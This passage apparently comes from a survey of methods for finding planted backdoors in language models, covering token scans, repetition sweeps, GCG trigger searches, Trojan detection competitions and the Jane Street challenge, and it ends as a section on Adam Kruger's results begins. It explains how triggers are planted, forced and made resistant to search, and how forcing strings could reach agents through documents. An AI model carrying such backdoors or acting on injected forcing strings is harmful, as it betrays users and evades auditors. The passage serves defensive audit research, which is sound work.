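Token scans can succeed when the trigger is a single token, the backdoor works and the payload is known. In these tests, which met those conditions, trying tokens one by one beat gradient searches, which again never recovered the trigger. On three of the models trained to mislabel harmful messages, the planted trigger worked on 83% to 100% of prompts, and nothing comparable stood out in the matched clean models.

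The abstract's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is too strong. In the last three rows of the table, almost anything switches on the behaviour, or enough other tokens do it better than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues call the trigger's first-place rank in the Qwen3-4B labelling test vacuous. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from backdoors that barely worked, since even the strongest tone backdoor in OLMo-3-7B worked on only 5% of prompts. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the trigger was also unreliable in the Apertus models, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

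The look-up also had two advantages an auditor would lack. The list of candidates always included the planted trigger, and the test always put it in the position used in training. A random draw of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include a particular single-token trigger 19% of the time. It would never include a whole phrase, such as the benchmark trigger "the year is 2027". For phrases, the experiment shows that an auditor could use the score to identify the right candidate, but would still have to come up with that candidate first.

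Semantic triggers were harder to identify. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases for Joe Biden, and in Llama-3.1-8B it also worked with "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", on up to 97% of prompts. A scan can reveal such a class of triggers without identifying the one the attacker chose. The backdoor that attacks a named person has no inserted trigger and works when a conversation is about that person. The judge in that test looked for hostility towards that person, whose identity an auditor would first have to guess.

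Testing every token in Llama 3's vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million answers and cost about $10,600 at the illustrative API prices used earlier. Screening each token on five prompts first would take only 640,000 answers. A trigger with a 97% success rate would pass all five prompts 86% of the time. If every other token had a 53% success rate, the median in Llama-3.1-8B, about 5,400 of them would pass too. At a 10% success rate, only one or two would. The scan is therefore more expensive and less conclusive on a model that is easy to jailbreak.

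To separate triggers from generic jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured curvature. They started from B, a number for how strongly the model's refusal direction is active, and calculated how changes in the input alter B's sensitivity to the weights:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. The largest singular value of M, σ₁, measures the strength of this connection. A candidate's score is σ₁ with the candidate divided by σ₁ without it. The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the normal refusal process and so lowers σ₁ sharply, while a generic jailbreak lowers it less. Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a score of at most 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. The paper sets the score limit at 0.70 elsewhere, so auditors can't yet treat either number as a standard.

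*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, concluded that no technique it tested reliably surfaced backdoors. It is very probably an earlier version of *ToxScreen*, so the two should count as one body of evidence. Their abstracts open with almost the same sentence, and Hughes and colleagues announced a paper for an ICML workshop in the post that described their earlier, smaller look-up. *ToxScreen* is more positive about token look-ups, but it still concludes that no method finds every backdoor.

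## Varying how many times a word is repeated

A repetition-count sweep changes only how many copies of a word or string the input contains. An auditor might send "blue" once, then twice, and so on up to 100 times, looking for a count at which the model's behaviour changes. A token scan inserts each token only once, so it would miss a backdoor that needs three copies of a word.

Asking a model to repeat something is a different test, because the repetition is in the output rather than the input. Kruger asked the Jane Street models to say "I hate you" 100 times to test whether they would comply, and he did not vary the number.

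Published cases of a sweep finding an unknown trigger are rare, so the argument for sweeps, and any advice on how to run one, rests on related evidence.

### Why a count might matter

The ninth-turn backdoor that Lu and colleagues built is the best reason to test different repetition counts. If a model can infer the turn by counting role markers, an attacker could probably train one to respond to the number of times a word appears.

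The number of copies also matters when an attacker trains a backdoor. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) varied the number of times a known trigger appeared in each poisoned example. This number greatly affected how well the backdoor worked after later fine-tuning, and the paper recommends one to three insertions. The experiment concerned building backdoors in older models, but it suggests that an auditor should test small counts first.

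### What long repetition does to a clean model

Repeating a word many times can make a model with no backdoor behave strangely. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word, did so several hundred times and then began producing unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied from the model's training data.

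Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, call it divergence when a model starts a repetitive task correctly, then abandons it but keeps writing. They spent $200 on queries to GPT-3.5 and recovered 27,171 distinct passages of memorised text, though how much they recovered depended on the repeated word. All 12 open models they tested diverged too, at very different rates, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 answers. These other models rarely produced memorised text, so an auditor is much more likely to see nonsense than leaked data.

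The cause was unclear until *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced it to attention sinks. An attention head computes a weighted average over the current token and the ones before it, and the weights must add up to 1. Models tend to put a large share of the weight on the first token, called the attention sink, which absorbs weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

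A model creates the sink in two steps. First, the earliest attention layer marks the first token. In LLaMA-2, the heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, so its output is distinctive. Then one or two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's activations, and these values attract attention in later layers.

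Repetition confuses the first step, because an average of identical values is the same as a single value. Suppose an input has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one word, and a head gives every position equal weight. The ordinary tokens then have this share of the average:

k / (k + n)

If a head weights all positions equally, 10 ordinary tokens get 17% of its attention when the word is repeated 50 times and 1% when it is repeated 1,000 times. At 1,000 copies, the head's output is almost the same as for the word alone, so the model marks each copy as if it were the first token. Real heads don't weight positions equally, but Yona and colleagues proved that the last copy's representation approaches that of the word alone as the number of copies grows.

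They also tested the explanation by switching off the responsible neurons, which sharply reduced the oversized activations on both the first token and the repeated ones. It is still unknown how the false sinks lead a model to recite its training data. The behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA-2.

The number of copies needed to create false sinks varied widely between models:

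| Model | Copies needed |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

It also varied between words. In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create the sinks. Strange output can also start well below the counts in the table. Pythia-12B, given one short word 50 times, wrote a passage about 3D printing that closely resembled a web page in its training data. So if 1,000 copies of one word disrupt a model and 1,000 copies of another don't, an auditor has probably learned something about the base model.

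The same mathematics makes very large counts poor triggers. In the equal-weights example, going from 10 copies to 11 lowers the ordinary tokens' share by 2.4 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 lowers it by about 0.001. A model would struggle to learn to respond to exactly 1,001 copies from that signal. It might learn to respond to "a lot of copies", and it might count better if other text separates them.

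There is little evidence about current models. Nasr et al. and Yona et al. tested models released by 2024, and neither team tested DeepSeek-V3, the base of Jane Street's large models. Nasr et al. report that their attack on ChatGPT no longer works but that the general problem of divergence remains. Yona et al. regard some vulnerability to repetition as inherent in this type of model, and their repair does not fully remove it. Long repetition will probably cause trouble in a 2026 model at some number of repetitions, which can be found only by measuring it on the base model.

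### The loops in Jane Street's model 3

Jane Street's model 3 often got stuck repeating itself, even when the prompt contained no repetition. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the word "banana" sent it into an endless loop, and that inputs such as "(.cow.)" and "(.King.)" also set off loops. Removing the marker that opens the assistant's turn led to more standard behaviour. Models 1 and 2 and the original DeepSeek-V3 responded normally to prompts similar to "banana".

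*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes more of these loops. Its two authors took the words "REF" and "deny" from an analysis of model 3's weights and tried short variations on them through the API.

| Prompt | Output |
| --- | --- |
| "REF FOR TRAN", "REF FOR CHEM" or "REF FOR COMP" | The token "fgfg", 2,048 times |
| "REF FOR ENG" | The prompt itself, repeated |
| "REF" as the start of the model's answer | A German passage about telegraph equipment, then one sentence 73 times |
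| "deny" as the start of the model's answer | In one case, an English textbook preface, then one sentence 126 times |

The figure of 2,048 looks like a clue, because it is a power of two and came up for three different prompts. But it was simply the API's limit on the length of an answer. The "REF FOR ENG" loop takes three tokens per repeat, so it would reach the limit after 682 full repeats with two tokens left over. The sentence counts have the same origin:

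repeats ≈ (2,048 − tokens before the loop) / tokens per repeat

A longer sentence gives a smaller count, and a higher limit would raise every count in the table.

When an answer is cut off at the token limit, an auditor learns only that the model had not stopped by then. If the chance of stopping were 1 in 10,000 at each token, 81% of answers would reach 2,048 tokens. At 1 in 1,000, 13% still would. An auditor can check whether the limit determines the number of copies by repeating the prompt with limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens. If the number of copies halves when the limit is halved, it comes from the limit. But a model that always stopped after 100 copies, well short of any limit, might have learned that number.

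The entrants suspected, but were not sure, that model 3's payload was endless repetition of "REF". In support, "REF" appeared both in their weight analysis and in the output of a copy of the model whose weight changes they had exaggerated. The base and sibling models replied normally, which also suggests that the loops came from model 3's own fine-tuning.

However, fine-tuning can cause loops by accident. Liquid AI, which builds language models, describes a training method that typically cut looping in its own models from 20–30% of answers to 1–2%, but longer training often created new loops. This is a vendor's account of a different kind of training, so it shows only that accidental loops are possible. Model 3 was a good candidate for them because its weights had changed about three times as much as model 2's and 1.5 times as much as model 1's.

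The entrants' mistake about model 1 is another reason to doubt their interpretation of model 3. After similar probing, they proposed that model 1's payload was endless repetition of "ODE", but it was the Game of Life. Model 3's loops are more likely a side effect than the intended payload, but nobody outside Jane Street can rule out the second explanation while the answer is secret.

### What a sweep costs

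Testing 130,000 tokens at every repetition count from 1 to 100 takes 13 million prompts in a single context. At the illustrative API prices used earlier, with 100 output tokens per answer, the calls would cost about $7,200. If the detector flagged 1% of the answers, checking them at two minutes each would take 4,300 hours and cost about $217,000. Testing in three contexts would triple both costs.

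Repeating a token enough times to reach the false sinks in Llama 3 is much more expensive. Testing every count up to 4,000 for one token uses 8 million input tokens, which cost $8. Doing this for the whole vocabulary would cost over $1 million for the input alone.

An auditor can avoid most of this expense by testing every count from 1 to 16 and then doubling the count up to 4,096. That makes 24 counts per token, or about 3.1 million prompts and $2,600 for the whole vocabulary. If a backdoor fires at 23 copies or more, the test at 32 will trigger it, and four more tests between 16 and 32 will locate the threshold. This schedule would miss a backdoor that fires only at exactly 23 copies. The steps are finer at small counts because a model can distinguish those more easily and an attacker can use them without sending a conspicuously long prompt.

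### When words and tokens diverge

The auditor counts words, but the model receives tokens, and a tokenizer often merges repeated text. Imagine a vocabulary that contains both "ha" and "haha", with a tokenizer that uses the longer token wherever it can:

| Copies of "ha" typed | Tokens the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 11 | 6 |

If a tokenizer merges two copies of a word into one token, ten copies become five identical tokens, while nine or eleven leave a different token at the end. The model might then behave differently at odd and even counts because of the tokenizer, which could be mistaken for a response to the number of copies. The token "fgfg" from model 3's loops could have this effect in a sweep of "fg". Putting spaces between copies helps only partly, because many tokenizers use different tokens for a word at the start of a text and the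 same word after a space.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports a related problem. Its gradient search worked directly on tokens, but some of the sequences it found became different tokens when converted to text and back. The authors added a check that rejected any sequence that changed. The same check is useful in a sweep, and the auditor should record the token count next to the word count. Someone with the weights can also feed the model an exact number of tokens, although a trigger found that way may be impossible to type.

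### Separating a count from its surroundings

Adding copies of a word also makes the input longer, so length alone could cause a change seen at 1,000 copies. Ordinary, varied text with the same number of tokens controls for this. The text needs to be varied because Yona and colleagues found that some pairs of different tokens create false sinks without exact repetition.

The same sweep on the base model gives a second control. If S is how often the suspect model behaves oddly, B is the same rate for the base model, wₙ is n copies of the word and uₙ is varied text of equal length, the effect to look for is

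E(n) = [S(wₙ) − S(uₙ)] − [B(wₙ) − B(uₙ)]

Suppose the suspect model behaves oddly in 60% of answers at 1,000 copies and in 15% for varied text. For the base model, the figures are 50% and 10%. Most of the suspect's 45-point rise also occurs in the base model, which rises by 40 points, so E is only 5 points. With 20 answers in each of the four groups, chance would typically shift E by about 19 points.

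Testing a prompt on sibling models can show whether a response is specific to one model. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the best candidate for model 2 looked close to a solution until the same prompt produced the same kind of answer from model 1.

Sampling only once at each count can mislead. If a model behaves oddly 5% of the time whatever the count, single samples at 100 different counts will show about five odd answers, and each will seem tied to a particular number. Taking several samples per count also helps detect backdoors that fire only sometimes. The samples should include some at higher temperatures (settings that make the choice of tokens more random), because models without backdoors are more prone to loops at low temperatures.

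Even a repeatable pattern can mislead. In the login test on model 1, the years 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 in the system prompt all led to plain-text password checks, but 2026 did not. This pattern had nothing to do with the planted trigger, though a similar one in repetition counts might have looked like a rule about numbers. An auditor who finds a promising count should therefore try the counts on either side of it, then the same count with a different word. If the other word works equally well, the particular word probably doesn't matter.

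All these controls make a sweep of the full vocabulary hard to justify, but testing a short list is practical. Testing 20 suspicious strings on model 3, its base and its two siblings, at 24 repetition counts with five samples each, takes 9,600 calls. Varied text at the same lengths adds 480 calls if all the strings share one set of controls.

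## Using gradients to search for a trigger

A gradient search uses the model's gradients to estimate which changes to an input would make a chosen output more likely. It builds its candidates from these estimates, whereas token scans and repetition-count sweeps work through a list fixed in advance. It requires the model's weights, so an auditor with only API access can't run it. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to produce jailbreaks.

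### How the search works

The auditor chooses a target text y of m tokens and starts with a string x of random tokens. The loss measures how unlikely the target is after x:

L(x) = −(1/m) × Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

A loss of zero means the model is certain to write the target. The version in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every vocabulary token at every position in x.
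2. For each position, list the K tokens whose gradients predict the largest fall in loss.
3. Make B candidates. Each is a copy of x with one random position changed to a random token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all B candidates and compute their true losses.
5. Replace x with the best candidate, even if its loss is higher than before, and keep a separate record of the best string so far.
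6. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The gradient at position i, written gᵢ, contains one number per vocabulary token. Replacing token u with token v at that position should change the loss by about gᵢ[v] − gᵢ[u]. This estimate is accurate for tiny changes, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so a swap predicted to lower the loss by 2 may raise it. Step 4 therefore computes the actual loss for the candidates.

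For a string of five tokens and a vocabulary of 130,000, one gradient computation estimates the effect of each of the 650,000 possible single-token swaps. A run of 300 steps with 128 candidates per step tests 38,400 of the 3.7 × 10^25 possible five-token strings. The search depends on partly correct strings having a lower loss than random ones. If only the complete trigger has any effect, the gradients contain no information about it.

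The search also needs a target payload y, because the loss can't be computed without it. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, raise this objection to using such methods in real audits, where nobody knows the response in advance. A related method, ARCA, searches for the prompt and output together, but the auditor still has to supply a formula that scores how suspicious an output is. A generic target is a poor substitute for the actual payload, because many inputs besides the trigger can produce it. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for five-token suffixes that elicit "Sure, here is", and they describe the method as well suited to finding jailbreaks.

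### Aiming at the golden ratio

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* first recovered the warm-up model's payload from its weight difference. It then used GCG to search for a trigger that would make the model output "one point six one eight zero three three nine", trying several trigger lengths.

| Tokens | Loss | String found | Produced the golden ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.202 | `_PI` | No |
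| 2 | 0.041 | `(pi extraordinarily` | Yes |
| 3 | 0.015 | `Pi _one` | Yes |
| 5 | 0.005 | `pi […] Micro trillion digit` | Yes |
| 8 | 0.002 | `@ pi memory after million positions {"` | Yes |

Every string contains "pi", although the search started from random tokens. Someone who read the last two could guess that the trigger involved the digits of pi. But the search never returned the 15 digits that Jane Street had planted.

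As the failure of `_PI` suggests, a low average loss can hide one very unlikely word. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, replaced the average with a function called mellowmax, which gives more weight to the least likely tokens:

mm(ℓ) = (1/ω) × log( (1/m) × Σ exp(ω × ℓⱼ) )

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on the j-th target token, and a larger ω moves the result closer to the worst token's loss. Suppose one of nine tokens has a loss of 1.8 and the others have a loss of zero. The average is 0.2, but with ω set to 4 the mellowmax is about 1.25, so the search keeps trying to lower that one token's loss.

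Shortening the target also helps. The entrants found that with a target of 100 repeated words, inputs with a low average loss often didn't produce the payload. Once a model has started repeating a word, the later copies are easy to predict, and they bring the average down. If the first word has a 1% chance and the rest are certain, the average loss is 0.046 for a 100-token target and 0.46 for a 10-token one. So the entrants cut their targets to between 10 and 20 tokens.

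Most of the strings in the table lost some of their effect when placed before an ordinary question. GCG had tuned them to work as complete prompts, and a following question changes how the model processes them. The entrants then ran the search with several sample questions attached and selected strings by their loss on other questions. Two of the resulting strings worked with new questions, but both still contained words related to the payload or to pi.

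Retokenisation caused other failures. Some token sequences had a low loss, but the tokenizer split their text into different tokens, so nobody could enter the original sequence by typing. The entrants converted candidates to text and back, and rejected any whose tokens changed.

A trigger that only barely forces its payload can fail when it is run again, even with identical tokens. Straznickas and colleagues forced every payload on their own computers, but their official scores were 97% and 98% because low-precision arithmetic gave slightly different results when the number of prompts in a batch changed.

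### The runs on the 671-billion-parameter models

Few entrants attempted GCG on the large Jane Street models, since it requires gradients through more than 600 gigabytes of weights. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* says only that its author could not get greedy searches to work. The two entrants rented a cloud machine and wrote their own software to split the model across its graphics cards. A run of 300 steps, with 128 candidates per step and four questions, then took under an hour for about 150,000 forward passes. At an illustrative price of $30 an hour, each run would cost less than $30, so computing was no longer the main obstacle.

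The main obstacle was choosing a target. The entrants assumed that each payload was one word repeated endlessly: "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. They had taken these words from copies of the models with exaggerated weight changes. GCG found a string for each model, mostly a jumble of languages, code and punctuation that contained the assumed word or a fragment of it.

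They then ran two controls. In the first, they swapped the payloads, for example by searching for a "Secret" trigger on model 1, and the losses stayed well above those for the model's own word. In the second, they searched for the same payloads on the original DeepSeek-V3 and found no reliable trigger. The controls were sensible, but the candidate for model 1 passed both and was still wrong. That model's published trigger is a Game of Life board, and its payload is the next board.

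The swap makes it unlikely that GCG could force any repeated word on any of these models as easily, and the base-model control does the same for the possibility that DeepSeek-V3 already had the weakness. Together, these results suggest that something in model 1's fine-tuning made "ODE" easier to force.

They don't show that anyone intended it. The entrants had picked "ODE" because model 1's own weight changes favoured it, so the word was tied to that model before the search began. A side effect of the fine-tuning would pass both controls as easily as a planted payload. (The word even starts with the letter that marks a live cell, which may be a coincidence.)

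A stricter control would be to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 on a narrow, harmless task, pick a word from its weight changes in the same way, and run GCG on that word. If this also produced a string that worked reliably, the original result would mean little. The entrants did something similar with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model, and found neither a coherent payload nor a string that worked on new questions. But broad instruction training of a small model is a poor substitute for narrow fine-tuning of a very large one.

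Their search would probably have missed model 1's trigger even with a better target. They required every string to work alongside four questions, but the board seemed to stop working as a trigger when "Solve this:" came before it. This requirement helped on the warm-up model but may have ruled out the correct trigger here. The payload also varies, since every board has a different successor. An auditor could target "r0c0", since both published answers began with it, but GCG might then find some other string that makes the model write "r0c0".

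The entrants had more confidence in "REF" than in the other two words. They also concluded that the set of inputs that trigger a planted backdoor is large and discoverable. This conclusion fits the warm-up model, but their result on model 1 is evidence against it.

### Many inputs, one output

GCG searches for any input that makes the model produce the target output, and the planted trigger is usually one of many. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 inputs of 20 tokens and 10^46 outputs of nine tokens. Under greedy decoding, each input leads to one output, so on average about 10^56 inputs produce each nine-token output. Models mostly produce sensible text, so far fewer inputs may produce a strange payload, but there is no reason to expect just one.

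A low loss therefore doesn't identify the planted trigger, or even the true beginning of an ordinary text. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) gives an example from a children's story in which the loss on the words that followed was 11.55 after the real opening and 10.11 after a line of gibberish from GCG. In a second example, the losses were 17.22 and 12.99.

In the warm-up model, the planted trigger was one of the weaker ways to get the payload. The entrant in ricsonc's thread who saw the digits of pi work in 8 of about 1,200 samples also tried a fill-in-the-blanks instruction that didn't mention pi, and it produced the golden ratio reliably, even with greedy decoding. Any search that ranks inputs by how well they produce the payload would put that instruction above the planted trigger.

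Some forcing strings work partly because they contain the payload's own words. "Pi _one" includes the first word of the target, and the strings for models 1 and 2 include "ODE" and "Secret". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search must exclude tokens with a strong natural link to the target response. Excluding them removes one source of false triggers but may also remove part of a real trigger that shares words with its payload.

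Inputs that produce the same answer can still affect a model's activations differently. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared two planted triggers with a GCG suffix on 16 examples where all three produced answers of similar meaning. The two triggers changed the activations in similar ways, especially in the middle and later layers, while the changes caused by the suffix were less similar to those of either trigger. The sample is small, and the comparison needs a second planted trigger as a reference.

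### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Two competitions tested how well people could solve this problem before Jane Street's. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor), each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, most of them ordinary-looking sentences. Ten triggers led to each of 100 payloads. Entrants got the weights of the suspect and original models, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to recover the other 800 triggers.

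The organisers scored recovery and forcing separately. The recovery score, called recall, takes each planted trigger, finds the most similar string among the entrant's guesses, and averages the similarities. It uses BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that researchers developed for machine translation. The forcing score measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when it receives the entrant's string. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these results for the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters:

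| Method | Recovery score | Forcing score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not reported |

According to Straznickas and colleagues, the winning team, no entrant correctly identified the planted triggers. The winners' recovery score of 0.167 doesn't mean they recovered a sixth of the triggers. Random sentences scored about as well, because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance.

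The winners tuned GCG to cut the average time to force a payload from 120 seconds to 17 on a single graphics card. At that speed, finding 20 strings for each of the 80 payloads would take under eight hours. However, the recovery score stayed at the level of chance.

This is because GCG usually moved away from the planted triggers even when the winners started it there as a test. In the final models, it stayed at only about 33% of the triggers, and at the rest it found a neighbouring string with a lower loss. Fifty steps reduced the loss by about 30%. In the models from the practice phase, GCG stayed at 5.5% of the triggers, and fifty steps reduced the loss by 70%. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, but none singled out the planted triggers.

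The winners also exploited an unintended property of the organisers' models. When they started the search from a known trigger for one payload, they could force an unrelated payload much more quickly, sometimes in one to three steps. They suspected that training had created some internal structure shared by the backdoors, but didn't establish what it was. The shortcut sped up forcing but didn't solve the problem of recovering the planted triggers. It also requires a known trigger, which real auditors would usually lack, along with the list of payloads and perhaps the base model.

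*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the recovery results and suggests that the gap between forcing and recovery grows with model size. Nobody has tested this on larger models, though the result on Jane Street's model 1 is consistent with it.

### The 2024 competition and its shortcut

Entrants in a 2024 competition came closer to the planted triggers, mainly by reducing the number of tokens to search. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each with a different trigger that switched off refusals when a user added it to a request. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the safety training data to make the backdoors strong. They ranked the 12 valid submissions by how harmful the answers became, using a reward model that gave lower scores to more harmful answers.

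| Entry | Total score over five models |
| --- | --- |
| No trigger | 12.0 |
| Second place | −29.7 |
| First place | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |

The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. Both top teams expected training on a trigger to change the embeddings of its tokens, so they compared the suspect model's embeddings with those of its four siblings. The winners kept only tokens that ranked among the 1,000 most changed in every comparison. For four of the models, this left 33 to 62 tokens out of 32,001. Sixty-two tokens make about 9 × 10^8 five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary. The runner-up also used the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English, and guessed missing pieces of one phrase.

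For the fourth model, the winners used gradients to find a string that made the model's usual refusal message less likely. The string scored −7.1, better than the planted trigger's −5.2 (lower is better), but shared no tokens with it. The runner-up recovered the planted trigger exactly and ranked below the winners on this model because the trigger scored worse than their unrelated string. An auditor who had both strings and chose the more effective one would therefore have rejected the planted trigger.

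Rando and colleagues warn that an auditor is unlikely to have several sibling models poisoned with different triggers. The shortcut also works only if training changed the embeddings, so it would have failed on the Jane Street models, where fine-tuning left them unchanged.

More recent work has recovered some short triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested a method called CSO on four models with up to 12 billion parameters, each with a backdoor that makes its answers longer. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30, while a baseline method scored 7 to 19. The score apparently counts correct tokens over ten runs. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar advantage over older methods on classification tasks, again with triggers of one and three tokens.

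These results show that recovery is possible, but the conditions were favourable. There are fewer accidental solutions when the string is short or has to work on many different documents. The change in behaviour to look for was also known in advance.

### When an unplanted input still matters

Whether an auditor should care about a forcing string that nobody planted depends on what the auditor has to decide.

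A company about to give a model access to its servers has good reason to look for strings that make the model run destructive commands. An attacker could put such a string in a web page or email that the model will read, and the damage would be the same whether or not anyone had planted a backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* raises this danger for agents. Straznickas and colleagues favour using such attacks before release to test and harden models. For this purpose, finding a string in 17 seconds per payload is useful even if the search never recovers the planted trigger.

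Forcing a model to output a text isn't always a threat, since a user can often get a clean model to write a harmless sentence, or even a dangerous command, by asking it to repeat the words. A string that forces the output matters when it gets past a safeguard or reaches the model through someone else's document. Filters that reject improbable text may stop GCG's gibberish, but they would let through a planted trigger that reads like a normal sentence.

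A string found by gradient search is weak evidence that a supplier tampered with the model, since similar strings may exist for clean models. Searching old logs for it won't reveal past uses of the backdoor, and blocking it leaves the planted trigger working.

The investigator could still compare how long GCG takes to force the same payload on the suspect model and on its base. A large difference would suggest that fine-tuning had affected that payload, as it did with "ODE". A small difference would be weaker evidence that it had not, because an attacker can train the model to resist the search. The organisers of the 2023 challenge did this, and Straznickas and colleagues found that payloads were harder to force from random starting strings in the final models than in the practice models.

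## Telling a trigger from ordinary odd behaviour

Every search described so far ends with a list of inputs that made the model do something odd. Entrants to the Jane Street challenge published many such inputs that were unrelated to the planted backdoors, including some that produced the odd behaviour on every rerun. Before sorting such a list, an auditor has to decide what would count as a backdoor.

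### What makes a condition a backdoor

Hughes and colleagues note that the instruction "Respond Spanish:" is mechanically much like a backdoor, because it switches on a behaviour that the model otherwise doesn't show. The instruction also fits the function g that Lu and colleagues use to define a trigger. So the if-then structure alone doesn't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary instruction.

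Intent might distinguish a backdoor from ordinary odd behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to perform a "malicious activity chosen by the attacker" when a trigger phrase appears. That definition excludes the Spanish instruction, but it also excludes the Jane Street warm-up model, because reciting the golden ratio is harmless. The definition is also hard to apply, since an auditor can't infer a motive from a model's weights or answers.

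Under a definition by origin, a behaviour qualifies if someone put it there on purpose, by training or by editing the weights. This includes the warm-up model and excludes accidents of fine-tuning. But developers also train models on purpose to follow instructions, so the definition again includes the Spanish example unless it also requires that someone concealed the behaviour from users.

A company that wants to deploy a model may care only about harm. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* discusses flawed code from DeepSeek-R1 as a possible effect of political or societal bias in the model. If a political word in the prompt makes the code less secure, the company has a problem whether or not anyone intended it.

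Jane Street's hint to entrants was that a trigger causes a dramatic change in behaviour, but what seems dramatic depends on what the observer expects. Someone who has never seen DeepSeek-V3 call itself Claude will find that dramatic, while a correct Game of Life step can be mistaken for ordinary helpfulness.

| Behaviour | Planted to do harm | Planted and concealed | Harmful | Surprising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
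| Answers in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" | No | No | No | No |
| Recites the golden ratio after the digits of pi | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writes insecure code in 2024, as an attacker intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone spots the flaw |
| Writes flawed code after political words | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Calls itself Claude after "hello claude" | No | No | No | To many entrants |

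The "planted and concealed" column matters most when an investigator is trying to recover a trigger, because the aim is to find what somebody put in the model, but harm matters more when deciding whether to deploy it.

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition of a classifier backdoor that does not depend on how the backdoor arose. The model must be accurate on normal inputs, and a single trigger must send most inputs to a chosen wrong category without changing how a person would classify them.

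The condition about human judgement rules out the Spanish example, because a person told to respond in Spanish would also do so. It doesn't rule out the 2024 example, since a competent programmer wouldn't write less secure code just because of the year. The condition applies only roughly to chat models, since people would disagree about the right reply to a prompt containing only a Game of Life board.

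### Whether the defender must know the payload

Hughes and colleagues claim that a defender must know the attacker's objective, but they limit this claim to "good" backdoors, which preserve the model's capabilities and its reasonable behaviour. They exclude other backdoors because a model with one would fail a regular audit and never be deployed.

Harmless conditions, such as a prompt being in Spanish, can cause false positives. Some also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a searcher who doesn't know the payload has nothing to look for.

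The claim about traces is the weaker part of Hughes and colleagues' case. It may hold for a model's ordinary answers, but Microsoft found that special tokens from the chat template can make a backdoored model reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data, including the trigger, before anyone has typed the trigger. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a backdoor that can be exposed this way is not a good one, but that would make their claim true by definition and of little use to a defender. Three entrants also recovered model 1's trigger without being told the payload, although they knew that a backdoor existed.

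False positives remain a problem, but a defender can reduce them without knowing the exact payload, because knowing its broad category is often enough. Someone auditing an agent that runs commands can look for any command that sends data out, and ignore unrelated oddities such as a reply in Spanish.

Knowing the payload doesn't guarantee detection either. Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the activation direction that corresponds to refusal at every layer, in backdoored and clean versions of six models. It was at most slightly smaller in the middle layers of the backdoored versions, and the researchers judged that this gap couldn't be used to detect backdoors. A defender who is confident about the payload can also be mistaken about what it is.

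### Adam Kruger's three triggers

On 23 March 2026, Kruger announced that he had solved the warm-up and all three large models. He had logged 5,131 test results in six weeks. His software flagged changes in identity, refusals and answer length, and he had a panel of five language models debate what to try next.

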